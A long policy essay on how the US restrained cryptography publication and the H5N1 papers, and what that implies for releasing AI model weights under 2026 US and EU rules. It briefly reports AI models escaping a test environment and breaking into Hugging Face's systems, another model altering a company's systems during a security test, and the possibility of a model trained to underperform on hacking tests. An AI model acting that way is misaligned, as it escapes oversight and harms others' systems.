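# Restricting publication in cryptography and H5N1 flu research, and what it teaches about releasing AI model weights

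## The two publication fights and the question of model weights

Between 1977 and 2000, the United States government tried to limit what cryptographers, the researchers who design and break codes, could publish and send abroad. In 2011 and 2012, a government advisory board first opposed and then accepted the full publication of two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Both disputes concerned dual-use research, which can be used for both good and harm. In both, the officials who wanted restraint had to find a way to impose it on people who mostly wanted to publish. There is now a similar dispute over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Some companies post their weights online for anyone to download, and officials in Washington and Beijing have begun to ask whether companies should remain free to do so.

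### Encryption and the NSA

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, in practice a secret number, can read it. For most of history, the sender and receiver needed the same key, so they had to share it safely before they could exchange encrypted messages. Embassies and armies could send keys by courier, but a bank with a million customers could not.

Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described in print in 1976, removes the need for a courier. Each person has two mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts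 Institute of Technology found a practical system of this kind, now known as RSA. Its security depends on the fact that a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from their product can take impossibly long.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had reasons to both welcome and fear this work. Good published ciphers help protect American communications, but foreign governments can use them too, which makes their communications harder for the NSA to read. A paper on codebreaking may also prompt a foreign government to replace a system that the NSA has been reading for years. Until the 1970s, the agency seldom had to weigh these interests in public, because nearly all serious American work in the field took place under government secrecy. Then university researchers without security clearances began doing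 it too.

The main events of the dispute:

- **July 1977:** An NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warns a society of engineers that publishing cryptography papers may break arms-export rules.
- **August 1977:** *Scientific American* describes RSA to general readers.
- **1978:** The government forbids two sets of inventors to disclose their encryption patent applications, then lifts both orders within months.
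- **February 1981:** A study group of the American Council on Education recommends that authors voluntarily show cryptography papers to the NSA before publication.
- **June 1991:** The programmer Phil Zimmermann releases PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad.
- **1993:** Federal investigators open a criminal inquiry into the export of PGP.
- **February 1995:** Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, sues the government over its demand for a licence to publish an encryption program.
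- **January 1996:** Prosecutors close the PGP case without charges.
- **November 1996:** President Clinton moves most commercial encryption from the arms-export list to the Commerce Department's list.
- **May 1999:** A federal appeals panel rules for Bernstein; the court later withdraws the opinion in order to rehear the case.
- **January 2000:** The Commerce Department lets people post encryption source code online if they notify the government.
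- **April 2000:** Another federal appeals court holds that the First Amendment protects source code.

### The H5N1 experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people, usually after close contact with poultry. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily between people. Virologists disagreed about whether it ever could. Some suspected that it couldn't, because it had had many years to adapt and hadn't done so.

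Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately tested whether H5N1 could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. Both teams found that it could, using ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Biologists call experiments like these, which give an organism new or stronger abilities, gain-of-function research.

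Supporters argued that the results would help health officials judge which viruses in poultry to worry about and prepare vaccines in time. Critics feared that the full papers would serve as instructions for a weapon, and that a virus might escape from a laboratory. Limits on publication address misuse but not accidents, which is partly why the debate later moved from the papers to the experiments themselves.

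The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) was at the centre of the dispute. It advises the US government on dual-use biology and cannot itself forbid publication.

- **September 2011:** Fouchier describes his results at a conference in Malta.
- **December 2011:** The NSABB recommends that *Science* and *Nature* publish the two papers without the details needed to repeat the work.
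- **January 2012:** Thirty-nine flu researchers announce a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind.
- **February 2012:** A World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favours eventual publication in full.
- **March 2012:** The NSABB reviews revised versions and supports publishing both; the US government issues a policy on the dual-use research it funds.
- **April 2012:** The Dutch government grants Fouchier an export licence for his paper.
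- **May 2012:** *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper.
- **June 2012:** *Science* publishes Fouchier's.
- **January 2013:** The researchers end their pause.
- **September 2013:** A Dutch court rules that Fouchier did need the licence.
- **October 2014:** The US government halts new funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS.
- **July 2015:** A Dutch appeals court sets the 2013 ruling aside.

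### Model weights and open release

A language model turns a user's text into numbers, performs a very large number of multiplications and additions on them, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic. The developer sets them through training, in which computers work through vast amounts of text and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's predictions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that training is very expensive and that the weights contain what the model has learned from it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without training it.

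The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* on 16 July 2026. K3 was at first available only as a hosted model, which people use over the internet while it stays on its provider's servers. Moonshot AI promised the full weights by 27 July, and they appeared that day on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. This made K3 an open-weight model as well, meaning that anyone may download, run and modify its weights. "Open-source" is too generous a term for most such releases, because it implies that the developer also publishes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full recipe for its data.

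K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (TechNews, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model is harder than storing it. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity, Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). An engineer at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, told Cheung and Wang for *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that publication therefore changes little, because few people have the computers to threaten China with such a model, and the United States, which has them, already has better models. The engineer's company publishes its own weights, and the argument concerns only threats to China. It is also weaker for smaller models, some of which run on a personal device.

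The provider of a hosted model can see each request, refuse some of them, close an abuser's account, correct a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. Someone who runs downloaded weights has no provider overseeing their use, which is sometimes why they choose them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Uren recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on their own machines and used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, without any sensitive data leaving the company.

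A developer cannot recall model weights once it has released them. It can delete the file from its own page, but it cannot find the copies on other people's computers, and the owners of those copies can pass them on indefinitely. They can also retrain the model, which can weaken the developer's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened safeguards this way by accident. A licence offers little protection. Meta's forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. The two sides of the policy debate hardly differ on whether developers can control released weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026 that opposes any prohibition, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

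### Who releases open weights in late 2026

American and French companies made most of the early open releases. Lambert's timeline in *Open Language Models* (2026) starts with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, followed later that year by the French company Mistral. Chinese models make up most of the list from 2025 onwards, beginning with DeepSeek's R1 in January.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December 2026, about three months behind the best closed ones. Moonshot had published the weights on 4 November, and its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, appeared only on 1 December. In September the leader had been Xiaomi, a maker of electric cars and consumer electronics (Franzen, *'Better than DeepSeek'*,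 2026). Because the lead changes this quickly, a rule that bound only one developer would leave several others free to publish models nearly as good.

Chinese companies have practical reasons for releasing the weights of their best models. American export controls limit their access to advanced chips, which Webster points out makes it hard to serve many users while also training the next model. If the weights are public, others can run the models on their own computers. Openness also helps companies earn trust abroad. Cheung and Wang quote an interview in which Zhipu's director of product said that American customers would not accept a hosted service from a Chinese company. The Chinese state also benefits, because its ministries and banks can run an open model offline on confidential data, and domestic chipmakers can tune their products to it. Still, each company decides for itself whether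 to release its weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba, which has published most of its Qwen family, held back Qwen 3 Max.

Misuse is the most obvious reason for governments to consider limits. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that users can often remove the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with hacking or a biological weapon, but he thinks an American ban would let China take over the field. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, adds the military concern that other countries could use American weights to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services.

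Much of the recent pressure in Washington comes from complaints about theft. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, that is, of training its model on the outputs of American ones, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sanctions. Their complaint would apply even if Kimi K3 were harmless, and a remedy for it might not address dangerous models. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

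The Chinese government has not settled the matter either. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable, which Webster reads as a tension the government has yet to resolve. The Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. At a roundtable of China's Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed that developers register basic models with a regulator, submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep models that bear on national security closed. Moonshot says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

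### The means of restraint

AI researchers looked to biology and computer security for precedents well before any of these models existed. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use, and critics called the decision futile or a publicity stunt. Later that year Whittlestone and Ovadya, in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), argued that "open or closed" was too crude. A developer decides what to release, when, and to whom, and can be cautious about one of these and open about the others.

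The methods of restraint in the two older disputes affected different parts of that decision. Secrecy orders forbade inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications, and under voluntary review, authors were asked to show the NSA their papers before publication. Export licences controlled what could go abroad, until litigants asked the courts whether computer code counts as protected speech. For the H5N1 papers, the NSABB proposed redacting the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers declared a temporary moratorium on their experiments, and the US government attached conditions to its funding. Journal editors made the final decision on what they printed, and download sites and cloud companies now have part of that role for model weights. Each method can be judged by whether it kept the material back, what drawbacks it had, and what it needed in order to work.

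## Secrecy orders and voluntary review before publication

Anyone who applies for an American patent must describe the invention well enough for another specialist to build it, and the Patent Office normally publishes the description. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can instead issue a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the application's contents. The NSA tried to use secrecy orders against two sets of inventors in 1978 and had to back down both times. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then asked cryptographers to show the agency their papers voluntarily. In 2026 the Trump administration made much the same request of the leading AI companies, but the request did not cover open-weight models.

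### How a secrecy order works

Patent Office staff screen new applications for anything that might affect national security. Locke, in *The Invention Secrecy Act*, compares the office to a funnel because it sees hundreds of thousands of inventions a year before the public does. Staff send sensitive applications to the Defense Department and other security agencies. In 1986 they sent about 6,000 of roughly 125,000 applications, and about 150 secrecy orders followed.

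If the agency's head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents has to issue a secrecy order. A 1980 report to the U.S. Congress complained that the Patent Office "waits table for invention secrecy". Once the order is issued, the inventor may not publish the invention, apply for a patent on it abroad, or describe it to anyone who did not already know of it. An inventor who knowingly breaks the order risks a $10,000 fine, two years in prison and the loss of the patent.

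The inventor can ask the office to lift the order, and can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Patent Office. The Act provides for lawsuits only over compensation. Inventors can claim compensation from the agency for the damage the order caused them, and can sue if the agency refuses. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic brought such a suit against the Air Force in 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' index of invention-secrecy records.

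In peacetime an order lapses after a year unless the agency renews it, but the Act suspends this limit during a war or national emergency. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, and its legal effects lasted for decades. According to the U.S. Congress report, orders could therefore stay in force without review until March 1979. The number in force reached 6,149 at the end of 1958, then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years. The cryptographers who received orders in 1978 came under these rules, so no official would have had to reconsider their cases for almost a year.

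The best-known secrecy orders are the ones that failed, which makes the method look weaker than it is. The Federation of American Scientists counted 5,520 orders in force at the end of September 2014. Agencies had added 97 in the previous twelve months and lifted 22. Many orders cover government-funded work by contractors who have security clearances and little reason to object. Daniel Gross studied the wartime version of the programme in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, a 2019 working paper. He found that secrecy seemed to keep sensitive technology out of public view, but that it also held back the inventions that would have built on it.

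### The orders of 1978

In April 1978, George Davida, who taught computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on his patent application for a device that encrypted computer data. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, a blog post about an internal NSA history, traces the application to a patent that credits a grant from the National Science Foundation. If that is the right patent, one part of the government had funded research that another was trying to suppress. Davida and the university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government lifted the order in June.

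Carl Nicolai and his three partners received their secrecy order the same month. Their "phasorphone" scrambled speech on telephones and citizens' band radios. It cost about $100, far less than similar devices, according to Time. The four men had turned down the NSA's offers of research contracts and then consulting work. A contract would have let the agency control the invention more quietly.

The agency's own staff disagreed about Nicolai's device. According to a passage from the NSA history reproduced by Vumetric (2021), a security news site, neither the research directorate nor the directorate that protects American communications wanted to classify it. Howard Rosenblum, who ran the latter, wrote that Nicolai had made sophisticated use of well-known techniques. He thought it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many unclassified systems of the kind existed. Others considered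 the device dangerous. Inman chose to "err on the side of national security", a phrase Schneier also quotes.

If the secrecy order had lasted too long, Nicolai would have lost his foreign patent rights even if the government had later admitted its mistake. By international treaty, an inventor has a year from the first application to file in other countries and keep the original date. Another reader of Schneier's post calculates that Nicolai's year ended on 20 October 1978, and that the application had taken five or six months to reach the NSA. Nicolai fought the order in public, the government lifted it in October, and he later obtained a Canadian patent.

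Publicity got the orders lifted without either inventor having to win in court. It worked partly because the agency had a weak case on the facts and partly because critics could describe the orders as an attack on universities and small businesses. In 1980 a House committee held hearings on *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, at which both Davida and Inman testified.

### The order on zero-knowledge proofs

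Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, had a similar experience in 1987. He and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, had found a way for people to prove who they are without revealing the secret that proves it, which mathematicians call a zero-knowledge proof. Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, gives the example of a dishonest shop that could use a customer's ordinary signature or card number to impersonate them, but couldn't do so with a zero-knowledge proof.

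The three applied for an American patent on 9 July 1986. On 6 January 1987, three days before the six-month review period ended, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order at the Army's request. By then they had spent half a year lecturing on the result at universities and conferences in America, Europe and Israel. *Moths to the Flame* quotes the letter in which Shamir told his colleagues to destroy their copies of the paper and warn everyone involved about the order. Nobody could have fully carried out this instruction, because the three had no list of who had heard the talks. They were Israelis and had done the work in Israel.

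The government withdrew the order within days of the news spreading among cryptographers. Landau writes that powerful sources intervened. Some of those involved believed the NSA was one of them, though no official confirmed it. Shamir attributed the affair to a bureaucratic mistake, because the application had mentioned possible military uses without specifying any.

A secrecy order works only if the government sees the work before anyone else does, which requires the inventor to want a patent, and if the work is still secret when the order arrives. Cryptographers seldom met these conditions. Diffie and Hellman published their idea in a journal. The inventors of RSA did apply for a patent, but only after *Scientific American* had described their system.

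Model weights meet the second condition until they are released, because a company can keep the file to itself, but they hardly ever meet the first, because a company doesn't need a patent to sell or give away a model. A patent application for a training method would not contain the resulting weights, so a secrecy order on it could stop the inventor from explaining the method and still leave the model free to circulate.

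### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman became director of the NSA in July 1977, the same month one of its employees wrote to a society of engineers about export rules. After the failures of 1978, he argued his case in public, which was unusual for an NSA director. In a speech in January 1979, he asked for a dialogue with the researchers and made clear that he might otherwise seek new legal powers.

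The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at the NSA's request. Its members came mainly from the professional societies of mathematicians, engineers and computer scientists, and included Martin Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. Baum, who as chancellor had defended Davida, co-chaired the group. It considered a compulsory review system with legal penalties, but in February 1981 it recommended a voluntary one on a trial basis.

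Under this scheme, the NSA would tell researchers which kinds of manuscript it wanted to see, defining the field as narrowly as it could. Participating authors would send in their papers before publication. If the agency wanted something changed or left out, it had to explain why, as far as secrecy permitted. An author who disagreed could turn to a five-member committee. The NSA's director chose two members, and the president's science adviser chose three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only give advice, and the author could ignore it and publish.

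Davida alone dissented. He argued that restraint would damage research well beyond cryptography, because no one could clearly separate the mathematics and computer science that ciphers depend on from the rest of those fields. He also thought that companies and private citizens needed good encryption, and that the agency should protect its advantage by doing better research than everyone else. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, saw the agreement as a sign that mathematicians were losing their freedom from government control, as physicists had at Los Alamos and biologists had in 1976, when federal rules on recombinant DNA arrived.

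The scheme was much milder in practice than its critics had feared. Some researchers sent in papers and others never did, and the NSA asked for changes to only a few of those it received. Those few requests are a poor measure of how many papers were sensitive, because authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit. The scheme had no penalty for authors and could not bind researchers abroad, and the field was growing quickly. Cryptographers began holding their own annual conference in Santa Barbara in 1981 and founded an international association soon afterwards. As more authors who had never agreed to take part entered the field, the scheme faded without anyone formally ending it.

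### The Corson report and NSDD-189

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that researchers in other fields with military uses should also submit their work for review before publication. He warned that if they refused, public anger at what the Soviet Union was gaining from Western technology might lead to harsher laws.

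The National Academy of Sciences appointed a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to examine the problem. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, appeared that September. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired much American technology, but found that very little of it had come from open university research. It advised the government to leave most research unrestricted and to classify the small part that needed secrecy.

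The panel described grey areas between the two, in which limits short of classification could make sense. It wanted four conditions to hold at once: the field was moving quickly from basic science to application; the work had direct military uses; its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit; and the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally strict controls. For government-funded work of this kind, the panel suggested that researchers send the manuscript to the funding agency when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not require them.

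The last condition is the hardest for model weights to meet. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is available to download, so the United States is not the only source of the capabilities found in weaker American open-weight models.

In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, but not industrial development or research that companies keep to themselves. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government must use classification. Agencies should decide whether to classify a project before they fund it. If they don't classify it, they may not restrict its publication afterwards, except under existing statutes.

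The directive gave university researchers a fairly clear rule, but it did not repeal the Invention Secrecy Act or the export laws, which were among the statutes that its exception preserved. It also offers little help with commercial AI. The government can ordinarily classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and a company that trains a model with its own money has not produced it for the government. A commercial model is also not fundamental research as the directive defines it, so the directive does not protect its developer.

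### Khufu and Khafre

The NSA could still ask a company to withhold a paper. Ralph Merkle, who had helped invent public-key cryptography in the 1970s, had designed two fast ciphers for Xerox, called Khufu and Khafre. Xerox sent his paper to the NSA for review, and in 1989 the agency asked the company not to publish it. Xerox did a lot of business with the government and agreed.

But other people already had copies of Merkle's paper, which had gone out for comment as usual. One reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who campaigned against limits on cryptography. In July 1989, apparently against Merkle's wishes, Gilmore posted it to sci.crypt, an internet discussion group, where readers anywhere in the world could save it. Merkle presented the work at the Santa Barbara conference the following year, and Shamir and his student Eli Biham soon published weaknesses in Khafre. If the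 paper had stayed secret, Xerox might have sold the cipher to customers who couldn't have learned about these weaknesses.

Xerox kept its promise, but the paper came out anyway. Voluntary review binds only the author or employer who agrees to it, and many other people handle an academic paper before it appears. A company can guard model weights far more closely, since reviewers can test a model without receiving the file. The government also had more influence over Xerox than over a professor like Davida because Xerox wanted government contracts, and the same kind of influence matters in the current dispute over AI.

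### The American review framework of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It had exposed tens of thousands of them, more than software makers could repair at once (Urwin, *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, 2026), so Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review for such models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

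A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, with the help of a classified test of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which it works with the government to choose. Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the first release to outsiders, which may be well before the public gets the model. Urwin writes that an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days and that people in the industry had pushed for about two weeks.

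Officials completed a more detailed framework at the end of July and have refused to publish it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who attended White House briefings. Citing such people, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, since a test of an early version may be a poor guide to the model the public will use.

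Even the companies have trouble consulting the rules. In September another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House had not let people at the early-August briefing photograph or scan the document, so they were essentially relying on memory. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* warned that firms that officials never briefed may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says the White House mostly left open-source developers out of the preview.

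Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued on 1 September for the text and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the rules.

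The 1981 scheme was much more open. The study group published its recommendations together with Davida's objections, so any author could read what the NSA was entitled to ask and where to take a disagreement. A developer who knew the hacking tests could train a model to do badly on them, which is a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret, but not the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell (2026), for *SCOOP*, that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

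### Whether the review is voluntary

Section 3(c) of the White House order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Formally, a company can decline to take part in the review or publish a model that worries the reviewers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats voluntary participation as a possible gap, since the review will miss the models of any major developer that declines.

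Critics reply that the government has shown companies what may happen if they don't cooperate. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes this argument most fully. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

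The Center leans towards the Democrats, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, made the same complaint. He told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

Both accounts can be right about the law, because the order grants no power to license models and the Commerce Department acted under separate, existing export rules. But the source of the power hardly matters to a company deciding whether to cooperate. OpenAI waited twelve days for permission that, according to the order, it did not need. These events happened before officials had finished the framework, so they are better evidence of the government's influence over American companies than of how the review has worked since August. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified, and that another administration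 might have done the same. It objects to the lack of safeguards, and wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and review by the courts.

Inman's scheme had also followed threats, in the form of secrecy orders and talk of new laws, but most cryptographers worked at universities and did not need the NSA's goodwill. The leading AI companies are much easier to influence than the cryptographers of 1981 were, because they sell to the government and can switch off a hosted model when an official demands it. The order also gives officials a say in which customers receive a model early, which could favour some businesses over others. Outsiders would struggle to detect favouritism because the partners' names are secret.

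On 29 September the president and several AI companies signed a further agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop models from breaking into other computers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges cover how a company supervises its models and do not stop it from publishing the weights. Amazon, which developed the open-weight model Ergo, is not among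 the six companies.

### The exclusion of open models

The August framework excludes open models and adds that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they are released. Of its known provisions, this exclusion matters most for model weights, because developers cannot recall open weights and a review could prevent harm only before release. The framework provides for voluntary review only of models that developers intend to keep on their own servers, whereas the cryptography scheme covered papers that were about to be published.

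One practical reason for exempting open models is that the strongest ones are Chinese, and a voluntary arrangement with Washington offers their developers very little. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Officials also seem to want open models to compete with a few large companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration appeared more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese rivals. The exemption may not last. Mitchell reported that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the arrangement to open models.

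MacCarthy (2026) argues for such an extension in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to exempt 1.2 from the tests that applied to 1.1 just because its weights would be public. He would make review compulsory, ban models that fail, and apply both rules to foreign models as a condition of entering the American market.

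Opponents say that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models as well. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, since the provider of a closed model can respond when that happens and the publisher of open weights cannot. A better answer is that a reviewer can test what the model can do with its safeguards removed. The safeguards matter much less if the model still can't give serious help with an attack. If it can, the developer learns this while it still has the only copy.

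A test of this kind is useful only if someone acts on the result. The American framework has no published standard for deciding that a model is too dangerous to release, and a voluntary review leaves that decision to the developer. MacCarthy's proposed ban would fill this gap, but Congress would have to pass it, and opponents would probably challenge it as a restriction on speech. The websites and cloud companies through which most people obtain and run large models would also have to cooperate.

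### The EU AI Act

The European Union already places legal duties on the developers of some open models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts free and open-source models from part of the paperwork required of other general-purpose models. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others.

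A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a developer up to three per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

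Neither the Act nor the American order requires a developer to get permission before release. According to the Act's preamble, early notification is especially important for models that a developer plans to release openly, because it may be harder to ensure compliance after release. A developer can often tell in advance how much computation a training run will use, so the Commission may hear of a model while its weights are still private.

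The law applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so being Chinese does not exempt Moonshot or DeepSeek. Fines are less likely to deter a developer that has no offices or paying customers in Europe, and some developers give their weights away. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would not affect copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

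## Export licences for code, papers and models

Export law reaches further than secrecy orders or voluntary review because it covers anyone who sends controlled items or information abroad, which can include anyone who publishes. The US government used it against cryptographers for more than twenty years. Licensing delayed strong encryption in ordinary commercial products, but it never kept the mathematics or the free software inside the country. It also left weak encryption code in web servers that still caused problems fifteen years after the rules changed. The Dutch government demanded an export licence for one of the H5N1 papers in 2012, and the US government demanded one for two AI models in June 2026.

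### How an export licence works

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of information and technology, as well as goods, services and money, across borders. The State Department keeps the Munitions List, which covers weapons and related items. The Commerce Department keeps another list, mainly of civilian items that also have military uses, and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An exporter finds the item's ECCN, checks whether the destination requires a licence, and if so applies for one, naming the recipient and the intended use. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications alongside Commerce. Exporting without a required licence can be a crime.

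If a professor in Wisconsin gives a foreign student controlled technology, or the source code of a controlled program (the version that programmers write and read), US law treats this as an export to the student's home country, even if nothing leaves the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, but not the many students and engineers on temporary visas.

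Authors get most of their protection from export controls through an exclusion for published material. The Commerce Department's rules do not ordinarily apply to information that anyone can get from a library, a bookshop or a public website, or to research that scientists intend to publish. Without this exclusion, a journal might need a licence for every foreign subscriber. The exclusion also makes the controls easy to escape, because an author who is free to publish information can end the control on it by publishing it. The government prevented this for encryption software for years by controlling the software even after it was public.

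### Joseph Meyer's letter

On 7 July 1977 Joseph Meyer, the NSA employee whose warning began the dispute, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose journals carried much of the new work on cryptography. He gave his home address and did not mention his employer. He pointed out that the Munitions List included encryption equipment and technical data about it, yet the IEEE was mailing such data to foreign subscribers and planning to discuss it at international meetings. The arms-export rules exempted published information, but a footnote made anyone who wanted to publish responsible for getting the government's approval first. If officials had enforced the footnote, the exemption would have protected only papers they had already cleared.

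The IEEE replied that authors and their employers were responsible for clearance. The researchers had to decide whether to risk prosecution by presenting their work at a conference at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyers told Martin Hellman that the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so he presented the papers of his students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig while they stood beside him. At MIT, the inventors of RSA had offered their paper to any reader of *Scientific American* who sent a stamped envelope. Thousands of people, many of them abroad, requested it. The inventors held the copies back while lawyers studied the rules, then mailed them in December.

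The government prosecuted nobody, and the NSA said Meyer had acted on his own. In 1980 the State Department clarified that its rules did not cover general mathematical and engineering information. The threat of export law delayed one paper by a few months, after a popular magazine had already explained its main idea.

### PGP and the printed book

Software was easier to control than papers. The State Department classed an encryption program as a weapon rather than as information about one, so it refused to apply the exemption for published information.

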